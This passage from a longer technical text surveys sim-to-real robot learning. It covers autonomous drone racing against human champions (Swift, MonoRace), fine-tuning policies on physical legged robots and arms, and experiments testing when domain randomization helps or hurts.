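World Labs also claims that its simulator ranks policies correctly. It tested each version of a policy in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials. That is many more real trials than in the phone-scan study, but they covered only one task, passing a cube from one arm to the other. The company says it is the first to combine training in simulation with simulated tests that predict real performance, but SimFoundry, whose authors include Fei-Fei Li, one of World Labs' leaders, had reported both a month earlier. The company acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and it varies physical properties during training.

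## Drone racing against human champions

Racing drones fly so fast that a simulator's equations are inaccurate even after system identification has corrected their parameters. At 100 kilometers per hour, the air around the four spinning propellers produces forces that are hard to derive from first principles. Camera images also blur, which makes the drone's estimate of its position drift. In first-person-view racing, pilots wear headsets that show video from their drone's camera and steer the drone through a course of square gates. Researchers can therefore time an autonomous drone against the best human pilots on the same course, a comparison that few other robot tasks allow.

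### Zero-shot flight in 2019

In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues trained only the vision network in simulation. The network took one camera image and output a direction and a speed. Conventional software then planned a short path and controlled the motors, so the network did not have to learn the drone's physics. The team randomized the textures, gate shapes and lighting in the training images. They describe the result as the first zero-shot transfer for agile drone flight, although the drone flew at only 2 meters per second in those tests.

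With two or four lamps lit, the network did as well as one trained on real images of the same track. With one lamp it did better, because the real training images covered only the two brighter conditions. On about 10,000 other real images, randomizing the lighting reduced prediction errors more than randomizing the gates' texture or shape.

The drone was still far slower than a professional pilot. On a 21-meter track with four gates, the best lap by a version trained on real images was 12.1 seconds, and the pilot's was 5.0.

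### Swift

Three years later, a drone from the same Zurich laboratory raced three human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called Swift. One part of Swift estimates where the drone is, and another decides how to fly.

Swift first estimates the drone's position using visual–inertial odometry, which tracks features between camera frames and combines them with measured acceleration and rotation. Small errors accumulate, especially when images blur, so a neural network also marks the corners of any gates in view. Swift can calculate the drone's position from these corners because it has a map of the track, and a Kalman filter uses the result to correct the drift.

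The control network is small, with two layers of 128 units. Its 31 inputs are the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners, and the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. Ordinary drone firmware turns these commands into motor signals. The team's simulated version of this firmware predicts those signals to within 1%. The team also modeled how the battery's voltage drops under load.

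The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1}-d_t) + \lambda_2\,e^{\lambda_3\delta^4} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the center of the next gate, and δ is the angle between the camera's axis and that center. The second term rewards pointing the camera at the gate, because seeing gates keeps the position estimate accurate. The third term favors smooth commands. A crash subtracts 5 points from the reward and ends the episode.

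Between two gates, the first term of the reward adds up to the distance covered, however long the flight takes. A faster drone still receives more reward overall because an episode lasts at most 1,500 steps, and it passes more gates in that time. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Swift's training did not use dynamics randomization. The team instead measured what the simulator got wrong and added it as residual models, in four steps:

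1. Train a first policy in the ordinary simulator.
2. Fly it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system tells the policy exactly where the drone is, while the drone records its own, less accurate estimates.
3. Fit one model to the errors in those estimates and another to the errors in the simulated physics.
4. Add both models to the simulator and train the policy for another 20 million steps.

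The physics errors were nearly the same whenever the drone flew in the same way, so a simple lookup was enough. For each simulated moment, the program finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and averages their leftover acceleration, the part that the equations had failed to predict:

$$a_{\text{res}} = \text{KNN}(s, c), \qquad k=5$$

where *s* is the drone's state and *c* is the commanded thrust. The recordings supplied between 800 and 1,000 samples.

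The estimation errors varied from run to run even in similar states, so the team modeled them with Gaussian processes, which describe a whole distribution of possible error curves. Nine separate processes covered position, velocity and orientation, with three numbers each. The main part of each one is a formula for how closely the errors in two states *i* and *j* should agree:

$$\kappa(z_i,z_j)=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (z_i-z_j)^\top L^{-2}(z_i-z_j)\Big)$$

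The vectors *z* describe the two states, and *L* sets how different the states must be before their errors become unrelated. Each curve drawn from the process drifts smoothly, as real odometry does.

One round of fitting residuals and retraining the policy was enough. A second round, using residuals fitted to new flights of the improved policy, changed the simulated lap time by only 0.02 seconds.

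To see which parts of Swift mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared it in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, the same kind of policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the track under ideal conditions. When the simulation included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic estimation errors, only Swift completed a lap, and its times were slightly slower than under ideal conditions.

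The tests favored Swift because the estimation errors came from the same Gaussian processes it had trained on. The team acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair and repeated one test after giving the alternatives the same error model. The alternatives then got further around the track, but only Swift finished reliably. This is good evidence that realistic estimation errors matter, but weaker evidence against domain randomization, which later drones used successfully.

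### Twenty-five races

A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-meter lap. The first drone to complete three laps won. Each human pilot had a week to practice and flew a drone with the same weight, shape and motors as Swift's.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | two-time MultiGP world cup winner | 7 | 4 |
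| Marvin Schaepper | three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. An evenly matched competitor would do at least that well about one time in five, so the score alone doesn't show that Swift was better. The times are stronger evidence. Swift flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from flying more slowly. Swift had no information about the other drone and always flew to minimize its expected finish time, whereas a human with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Humans can also fly on after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from one.

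Swift gained most of its time on the human pilots at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, and in tight turns. In the split-S, a descending half-loop through two gates, one above the other, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimized over a longer stretch of track, whereas human pilots plan only about one gate ahead.

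Swift and the human pilots flew similar drones under different conditions. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculated a top speed of roughly 20 meters per second from Swift's published recordings. At that speed, a drone travels 0.8 meters in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 meters in 220. Swift also had an inertial sensor to measure its acceleration, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. The pilots had the advantage of faster cameras, which delivered 120 frames per second compared with Swift's 30.

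Swift used no outside sensors during the races, but its residual models depended on motion-capture data from the same hall. Its vision system also needed the track to look as it had during training and could fail if the lighting changed, whereas the human pilots coped easily with such changes. Loquercio and colleagues had reduced this weakness in 2019 by training on randomized images, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training Swift's gate detector and error model under more varied conditions.

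### Why learned control won

Optimal control was the established approach to fast flight, and it uses an exact mathematical description of the drone. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) investigated why reinforcement learning beat it. They compared a learned policy with two versions of model predictive control, which computes the best commands for the next short stretch of flight, carries out the first one, then repeats the process. One version tracked a precomputed fastest trajectory that specified where the drone should be at every moment. The other, contouring control, followed a path but set the timing itself.

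All three used the same simple drone model for design or training. The learned policy also trained with randomized drag and thrust. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate:

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, with added delay and varied thrust and drag | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic aerodynamic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
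| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust nearly all the time, so the drone has no thrust left to correct errors. As with Doyle's controller, being optimal for the model does not guarantee a margin on the real machine. Earlier teams had made trajectory tracking work on a physical drone by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. The success rate was 100%, but the lap time was 6.12 seconds.

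Song and colleagues then separated the optimizer from the goal. Trajectory tracking minimizes

$$\sum_k \|x_k-x_k^{\text{ref}}\|_Q+\|u_k-u_k^{\text{ref}}\|_R$$

the weighted differences between the actual and planned states *x* and commands *u*. The learned policy instead maximized progress toward the next gate, with a small penalty on rotation:

$$r_k=\|g_k-p_{k-1}\|-\|g_k-p_k\|-b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

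where *g* is the gate's center, *p* the drone's position and ω its rotation rate.

Reinforcement learning minimized tracking error less well than model predictive control, and both failed under realistic aerodynamics. When the same learning algorithm maximized gate progress instead, its policy passed every gate in the realistic simulator, even without randomized training. The advantage therefore came from the goal. If a drone flying at 20 meters per second falls 50 milliseconds behind schedule, it is a meter from its planned position. Minimizing the tracking error then means making up that meter, either with thrust the drone may not have or by cutting a corner. The gate-progress reward has no schedule, so the best action is to fly to the gate from wherever the drone is.

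These results seem to conflict with Swift's ablations, in which policies trained on idealized physics, even with randomization, failed to complete a lap when tested with more realistic aerodynamics. The two projects shared a laboratory and based their realistic aerodynamic models on the same earlier work. Song and colleagues had carefully measured their drone and simulated its delay, so their simple model may have been closer to reality. The tracks and drones also differed.

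In June 2022, Song and colleagues' policy also flew faster laps than Vanover, Bitmatta and Schaepper in time trials on another track. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights tested control much more than vision.

Conventional control can still be competitive. Bosello and colleagues, at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, used model predictive control with a trajectory planned for a thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, although its motors could produce about 7 times. They added a predictor to compensate for delay. In a hall equipped with motion capture, their drone averaged 4.65 seconds per lap while using only its own sensors. World champion Minchan Kim averaged 4.71 seconds, but his best lap was far faster, at 3.84 seconds against the drone's 4.40. The difference in averages means little, because the drone flew only six such laps, and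 leaving out one 15.75-second lap would bring Kim's average down to the drone's.

### Racing without motion capture

The TII team then rebuilt Swift's track, as closely as it could, in a hangar without motion capture. Sunlight through the windows changed during the day, so the team retrained the gate detector on images from the hangar. It did not correct the position estimates or the controller with exact position data. Kim averaged 5.80 seconds per lap and the drone 6.02. The drone's lap times were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds compared with Kim's 0.40, but it crashed four times to his two. Three of its crashes were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them.

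In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition that banned motion capture. Every autonomous team flew the same type of drone, with one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. The track had 11 gates, and each race lasted two laps. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial with a system that Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace*.

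Like Swift, MonoRace detects gates with a neural network and combines the detections with inertial measurements, but its control network commands the four motors directly, without firmware in between. The control network has three layers of 64 units and issues commands 500 times per second. The team estimated the drone's physical parameters from fast flights, then used domain randomization instead of residual models.

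The team trained several networks and named each after its fastest real time in whole seconds. M16 flew in the final, M17 won the time trial and M23 was the most reliable. Most parameters varied by 40% to 50% in either direction, but M16 had much narrower ranges for some of those that matter most for speed:

| Property | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust at a given propeller speed | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
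| Highest motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Drag proportional to speed | ±20% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Motor lag | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |
| Effect of each motor on roll and pitch | ±45% | ±40% | ±50% |

A policy that must work with half the expected thrust can't rely on turns that require all of it. The networks also had different rewards, so the randomization ranges explain only part of the difference in speed. During M16's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%, but the drone still finished.

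The training simulator didn't model motor temperature. An early policy learned to switch the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum, which overheated the real motors. The team then added a penalty for large changes in the commands.

*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more conventional entry from the Korean university KAIST. The drone followed a planned trajectory with model predictive control and finished third in the time trial. Its top speed there was 43 kilometers per hour, while MonoRace reached just over 100 on the competition track. Both teams used the same drones, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the control method, because KAIST processed 30 camera frames per second to Delft's 90 and chose methods that it could deploy quickly.

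### Good lap times, bad crash forecasts

The Delft team ran each network 100 times in simulation with every parameter randomized by 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were much less informative, because all the networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs. In real flights, M23 completed 88% of 43 attempts, but M17 completed only five of seven.

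Lap times depend mostly on thrust, drag and the route, all of which the simulator modeled. Many crashes came from errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which the simulator left out because it gave the policy the exact position. Swift had been trained with such errors, generated by Gaussian processes, but fitting those processes required motion capture, which the Abu Dhabi rules prohibited.

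Both of M17's crashes began with accelerometer errors. Hard turns and vibration pushed the sensor past its limit of 16 times gravity, beyond which its readings could be wildly wrong. The position estimate then drifted until the drone hit a gate. To fix this, the team had the drone predict its acceleration with the simulator's equations and use the prediction whenever it differed from the measurement by more than 22 meters per second squared. M17 finished all three flights with this correction, compared with two of four without it.

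The cameras' long cables also bent under high acceleration and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. MonoRace discarded gate corners that didn't fit its current estimate, and it once completed the course with half its images corrupted. In the flight with 75% corrupted images, it went more than 25 meters without a usable image, passed one gate and crashed into the next.

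Impacts and repairs also changed the camera's angle on its flexible mount. The team had no outside measurement of the drone's position, so it used the gates to estimate the camera's angle. A program projected the mapped gates into the recorded images and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the projections overlapped the gates the network had detected. Forty rounds of adjustment after one flight recovered the angles to within about 1 degree.

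### Finals in Abu Dhabi

The 2025 event ended with a knockout between the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots. Bahnam and colleagues report that MonoRace beat three human world champions in a row. Its first two wins took 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. Neither opponent has a recorded time for those races, which suggests that neither finished. Even so, both of MonoRace's times were faster than the three pilots' fastest recorded time in the knockout, 19.71 seconds.

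The published results list no time in the final for either M16 or its opponent, a pilot named Yuki, so probably neither completed the course. Bahnam and colleagues don't explain how the organizers chose the winner. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that had flown farther won. A similar rule could account for the Delft victory.

MonoRace also could not detect other drones. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, it caught up with slower ones, flew into one and placed third.

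In January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi, although TII had set the fastest autonomous lap. The final required five wins, so it tested reliability far more than the single heat that decided the 2025 title.

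## Continuing to learn on the physical robot

Swift's team used 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator, then did all further training there. Engineers can also fine-tune a policy that already works to some extent, which means they keep adjusting its weights with data from the physical robot. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of James and colleagues' grasping policies from about one in three to about four in five after a day of practice. Walking robots need more preparation than a robot arm above a tray, which can't fall over and is at almost no risk from a missed grasp.

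### Practice on a lawn

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) used the Unitree A1, the same four-legged robot as in the RMA experiments. They wanted the policy's weights to keep changing on the robot, unlike RMA's, which stayed fixed. They first trained policies in simulation to copy a dog's pacing gait, in which both legs on one side swing forward together, and a sidestep created by an animator. Each skill had its own network, as did getting up after a fall.

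The team then put the robot on a lawn, a carpet, a doormat with crevices and a memory-foam mattress. On each surface, the policy first collected 5,000 steps of experience, about two and a half minutes of movement. After that, the robot alternated between attempts and updates, using the same learning algorithm and reward as in simulation.

Real experience is scarce. RMA's 1.2 billion simulated steps would take a real robot more than four months of nonstop walking. Two hours at Smith and colleagues' rate of 33 steps per second yield at most 240,000, so the algorithm has to reuse each one many times. That makes errors in the Q-function more dangerous. The policy moves toward the actions with the highest predicted reward, including any that the Q-function overrates, and repeated updates on the same data can amplify the mistake. The team therefore trained ten Q-functions and based each update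 on the lower of two picked at random:

$$y = r+\gamma\min_{i\in M}Q_i(s',a')$$

Here *y* is the value that training aims for, *r* is the reward just received, *M* is the random pair, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. (The full formula also rewards varied actions.)

A simulator can compute the reward exactly, but a robot on a lawn has to measure it. Half of the A1's reward depended on how closely its joint angles *q* followed the target angles $\hat q$:

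$$r^{\text{pose}}=\exp\Big[-5\sum_j(\hat q_j-q_j)^2\Big]$$

The joint-angle term of the reward is 0.55 if all 12 joints are off by 0.1 radians, and almost zero if they are off by 0.3. The joint sensors measured these angles directly. Another quarter of the reward depended on how the body moved, which the robot had to estimate. Whenever a foot touched the ground, the software assumed it was stationary and calculated the body's speed from the leg joints. Indoors, this speed agreed acceptably with motion capture. On grass the feet sometimes slipped, so the calculated reward was probably wrong at times.

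The robot also had to get back on its feet after each fall. It used a recovery policy trained in simulation by dropping the virtual robot from about half a meter at random angles. On the real A1, this policy worked every time on all the surfaces, without fine-tuning. To stay on the lawn, the robot paced forward or backward, whichever would bring it closer to its starting point. If it still wandered off, a person carried it back.

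Before fine-tuning, the forward policy made little progress on the grass and the backward one tended to trip. After less than two hours, the robot paced steadily in both directions and rarely failed. Indoors, the sidestepping robot at first twitched violently and fell. Within two and a half hours on each surface, it moved consistently without stumbling. Those times include changing batteries and dealing with malfunctions. The team ran each policy ten times before and after fine-tuning, and the average reward rose in every setting, most of all on the lawn and the mattress.

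Smith and colleagues compared their method with RMA only in simulation. They deliberately trained every method on flat ground only, whereas the original RMA had also been trained on uneven terrain. RMA did well on similar ground but much worse on rugged or very slippery ground, where fine-tuning kept improving performance. The comparison therefore shows what happens when designers fail to anticipate the terrain, but it is weaker evidence of how often RMA would need fine-tuning.

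### Retraining in a corrected simulator

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used real data differently. Their robot was the Unitree G1, a 1.35-meter humanoid, and they wanted it to jump, kick and balance on one leg. They left the trial and error to the simulator:

1. Train policies in simulation to copy human movements from videos.
2. Run these policies on the real robot and record its motion with motion capture.
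3. Train a "delta action" model, which changes the simulated robot's commands so that it moves as the real one did.
4. Build this model into the simulator, keep it fixed, and continue training the policies.
5. Run the retrained policies on the robot, without the delta action model.

In the third step, the program puts the simulated robot into a recorded state and applies the recorded action plus a correction. The model earns more reward the closer the simulated robot comes to the next recorded state, and loses some for large corrections. The corrected simulator then computes

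$$s_{t+1}=f^{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t+\pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $f^{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $\pi^{\Delta}$ is the correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong. Replaying a recorded jump then sends the simulated robot too high, so the model learns to weaken the leg commands. The policy has to learn to jump with weaker legs. The real robot's legs are already weak, so the fifth step leaves the correction out.

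Gao and colleagues would have needed more than 400 recorded clips to correct all 23 joints, but the jumps and kicks quickly overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. So they used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to simulate.

On the real robot, the average position error for a kick fell from 61 to 50 millimeters. For a basketball celebration that was not among the recorded motions, it fell from 159 to 112 millimeters. The paper's conclusion claims reductions of up to 52.7% in sim-to-real tasks, but the published real-robot position errors fell by at most 30%. The real-robot tests compared ASAP only with the original policies, so they can't show whether another use of the same recordings would have done as well.

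For that comparison, they used a second simulator, Genesis, in place of reality. On the hardest motions, the average error was 129 millimeters with ASAP and 175 without any correction. Fitting parameters such as mass and center of mass gave 186, and a residual model that corrected the simulated motion instead of the commands gave 190. Swift's residual model had worked in that way, but a drone has far fewer moving parts. Gao and colleagues attribute the humanoid model's poor result to overfitting, with errors that grew over time. In another test, adding random noise to the actions reduced the error too, but ASAP reduced it further, to 126 millimeters. (For the best noise level, the paper gives 150 in one place and 173 in another.)

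Each approach avoids one of the other's problems. Smith and colleagues did not need to know what their simulator lacked. The A1's rubber feet deformed on the carpet in a way that the simulator did not reproduce, but practice still improved the gait. ASAP can correct only errors that changes to the ankle commands can reproduce, and it needs motion capture, which is unavailable on most lawns. However, its policies explored in simulation, where falls do no damage. Of the two projects, ASAP was still the one in which robots broke, because the jumps had to be recorded on physical robots.

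These papers provide too little evidence to estimate how often training damages hardware per hour of use. Gao and colleagues do not report how many hours the two G1s were used before they broke, and Smith and colleagues mention malfunctions without describing or counting them.

### Training with a person at the controls

Robot arms can learn some tasks without a simulator if a person helps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first guides the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A small network learns to recognize success from these images, and its output is the only reward for completing the task. A policy can learn to exploit the network's errors, just as it can exploit a simulator's, so the team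 collected more examples of images the network had misclassified where necessary.

The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the robot begins to practice. Whenever it gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects it and hands back control. Half the data in every update comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from the robot's practice. The operator steps in often at first and hardly at all by the end.

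| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
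| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate. On most tasks, the imitation policies had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections, so the difference comes mainly from learning by reward. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation, because its algorithm gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner.

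Each percentage comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score could reflect a true success rate as low as 97%. This is much stronger evidence than the ten trials used for many robotics results, but it applies only to the setup in which the robot practiced. Luo and colleagues varied the starting positions but did not randomize conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured surroundings. Each new task also requires training from scratch.

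### What the safeguards cost

Reinforcement learning has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and on a physical robot some of them are harmful. The simplest protection is to limit the robot's commands. For tasks with contact, HIL-SERL's low-level controller treats the arm as if a spring connected it to its target position, and limits how far away the target can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter and a limit of 1 centimeter, for example, the spring can't pull harder than 10 newtons. The policy can explore with random actions without crushing a connector, but it can't learn anything that requires a harder push. For the Jenga whip and the pan, HIL-SERL bypasses this controller and commands forces directly. Smith and colleagues smoothed the A1's joint targets with a filter, which prevents jerks but also delays sudden corrections.

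A recovery policy saves labor, but it acts only after the robot has fallen, and it must transfer to the real robot before any other policy can be trained there. For the humanoid, Gao and colleagues trained a separate walking policy that took over after each motion and kept the robot balanced until the next one.

HIL-SERL needs a person to be available to intervene throughout training. Without demonstrations or corrections, success was 0% on all three tasks the team tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping the object, 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard. The operator also has to avoid long takeovers that end in success, because they make the Q-function overestimate how well the policy will do in situations it can't yet handle by itself. A person can't correct a whip in mid-swing, so for Jenga the team relied on 30 demonstrations.

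Engineers can also use residual reinforcement learning, which keeps a working policy fixed and learns only a small correction to its actions, so the robot stays close to familiar behavior. This works only if the original policy is nearly good enough. Luo and colleagues tried it on top of policies trained by imitation. It succeeded in 97% of attempts at flipping the object, compared with 46% for imitation alone. It never succeeded at the memory card or dashboard tasks, where imitation alone had succeeded in 12% and 35% of attempts. They explain that a poor starting policy can make the subsequent learning fail, and that the starting policy was poor for precise assembly. ASAP's ankle correction is small to reduce the amount of data needed, which also limits the simulator errors the model can repair.

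### Losing earlier skills

Fine-tuning can also damage what the policy learned earlier. In the delayed-joint example, suppose that training with many different delays produced a cautious gain of 20. The robot then practices in a laboratory where the delay is always 10 milliseconds. A gain of 50 is stable there and removes errors several times faster, so fine-tuning raises the gain. If the delay later rises to 40 milliseconds, the joint becomes unstable, and the laboratory data would have contained no sign of this danger. The risk is broader in a neural network because the same weights serve many situations, so adjusting them for grass can change what the robot does on carpet.

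Smith and colleagues cleared the simulated experience before real training because simulated and real physics might differ too much, but this also removed data that could have preserved the old behavior. The recovery policy had its own network, so it could not change while the robot practiced pacing. But they fine-tuned for each surface separately and did not report whether a policy that had adapted to memory foam could still sidestep on carpet. Keeping a separate policy for every surface avoids the loss, but the robot then needs a way to choose among them. Engineers could also mix old data into each update, if they have kept the data and have time for the extra training.

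### Large policies

Forgetting matters more for large vision-language-action models such as π0.5, because they have more skills to lose. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a successor to π0.5, built by the company Physical Intelligence, learns from its own experience. After training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the model practices each task on real robots, while people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over.

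A second network, the value function, looks at the images and predicts how many steps remain until success. Its output *V* is the negative of that number, and each step costs 1 point. The advantage measures whether a series of *N* actions did better than predicted:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where *r* is the reward and *o* is what the robot observes. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. The program labels the actions "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and always labels human corrections "positive." The model trains on all the actions together with their labels. To get its best behavior, engineers then run it with the label "positive." Clumsy attempts are therefore useful too, because the model learns to associate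 them with the other label.

These updates happen between rounds of practice, so the weights don't change while the robot works. After each round, the team fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the data for that task, instead of continuing from the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. However, every round repeats earlier training, and every task gets its own specialized model.

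The method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company ran all of these tests itself. Even its expert operators could not correct the robot with perfect consistency, and the team notes that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for finer qualities such as speed.

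Someone still has to judge whether the robot succeeded, and several groups are trying to automate that. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a team at Shanghai AI Lab used one model both to choose actions and to estimate the robot's progress, which served as the reward. Success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Human help made learning about 50% more efficient and raised final success to as much as 100%. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses vision-language models to generate rewards for real robots. These methods don't need a new classifier for each task, but a policy can still learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

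Most of these methods still use reinforcement learning for the whole task. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes recent work on fine-tuning large models with human corrections for doing this and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see. These methods also still need people. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method that aims to learn more from each correction, starts every task with 20 human demonstrations and keeps an operator at the controls during training.

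## Where domain randomization falls short

Domain randomization is meant to avoid the hours of robot time that fine-tuning takes. But it lengthens training and often makes the robot slower or less precise. Since 2020, several teams have tested on physical robots whether simpler methods work as well.

### A four-legged robot without randomization

An earlier project used randomized dynamics to train policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree, but the policies still needed adaptation on the real robot. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained Laikago to trot and pace without randomizing the dynamics, and their policies worked on the real robot immediately.

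Each policy corrects a crude reference motion, in which the legs lift in a smooth wave and the body moves at constant speed. The corrected joint angles go to a controller that computes each motor's torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(j_d - j) - k_d\,\dot j$$

Here *j* is the joint's angle, $j_d$ is its target, and the gain $k_p$ sets how stiffly the motor pulls the joint toward the target.

The team then made the conditions harder until the robot could no longer keep its balance for 10 seconds. The table shows the most that the policies tolerated:

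| | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulated figures are averages over three policies, while only one policy per gait ran on the robot. The policies paced and climbed better in simulation than on the robot. Even so, the tolerances for mass and delay were far larger than the simulator's likely errors. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay is typically under 4 milliseconds.

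The earlier project's policies received no estimate of the body's velocity, and its motors had a gain of 220, whereas Xie and colleagues used 40. They tested each of the earlier choices separately, with a gain of 160 instead of 220 because higher gains can make the robot unstable. Pacing policies without the velocity estimate often fell sideways on the real robot, and trotting policies with stiff motors also failed. Randomizing mass, inertia, gain and delay did not fix either design, and adding sideways pushes during training did not make up for the missing velocity estimate.

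Stiffness matters most when a foot touches the ground at an unexpected moment. If the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, a gain of 40 adds 4 newton-meters of torque, and a gain of 160 adds 16. With soft motors, the policy in effect chooses forces rather than positions, so an early or late landing changes little. Stiff motors keep driving the leg toward the planned angle, and Laikago sometimes kicked a foot backward before it had touched the ground.

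Randomization also had side effects. In simulation, it raised the delay that the pacing policy without velocity feedback could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, which is of no use on a robot with a delay of 4 milliseconds, and it cut the extra load the policy could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms. In the well-designed trot, randomization lowered the top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing only the delay worked much better, raising the longest tolerable delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds in both places.

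Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization can be neither necessary nor sufficient, and advise engineers to randomize only the properties whose errors matter. Their evidence, however, covers one robot and fairly gentle gaits, and they note that the Minitaur needed randomized delay and ANYmal needed its actuator network. They also tuned the gain by trial and error, so they put some of the effort that randomization would have taken into design.

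Finding which properties matter is still largely trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied only a few properties, but over wide ranges, because this made tuning easier. Randomizing the actuator gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle.

### Random forces instead of random parameters

Choosing the ranges is hard when a simulator has dozens of interacting parameters. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested a much simpler method, random force injection, which keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and applies a random force to each joint and movable object at every time step. The engineer chooses only the largest force in each direction, which requires 7 to 13 numbers, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for full randomization of the same tasks.

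They tested both methods on a Sawyer robot arm. It had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a marked spot. The table shows the real successes of policies without memory:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |
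| Random forces, plus sensor noise and delay | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 |

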